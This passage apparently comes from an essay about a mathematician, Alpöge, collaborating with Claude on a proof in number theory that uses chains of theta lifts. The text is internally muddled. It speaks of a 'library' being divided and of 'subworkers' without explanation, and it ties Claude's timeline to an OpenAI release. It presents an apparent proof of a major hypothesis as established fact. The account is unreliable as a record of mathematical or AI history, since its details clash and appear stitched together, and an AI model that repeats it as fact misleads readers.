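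The difficulty was finding something like multiplicity for whole numbers. In polynomials, you can detect multiplicity by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and guided the work towards a corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

His example is a suggestion about theta lifts, which transfer a function with certain symmetries to a setting with different symmetries. They had considered applying several in a row, each imitating an extra degree of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of lifts whose length was the square root of X, where X is the number up to which primes are counted. For primes up to a million, that is about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

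Alpöge also says that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof required, and that he announced the proof before he had fully learned the surrounding theory. To that extent, the library was divided. He contributed the analogy and a sense of where to look, while Claude had the technical knowledge to carry the analogy through. Unlike subworkers, they had a long exchange in which each could respond to the other. The work took about six weeks, from OpenAI's release on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

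It is harder to say whether Claude needed Alpöge's part of the library. In August, with only a non-mathematician's encouragement, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis. In November, it succeeded with Alpöge, an expert who had prepared for the problem since he was a student. But OpenAI published its results between the two attempts, and Alpöge may not have used the unreleased research version of Claude that Anthropic used in August. Nobody has reported giving the November model the same papers and the same six weeks without him.
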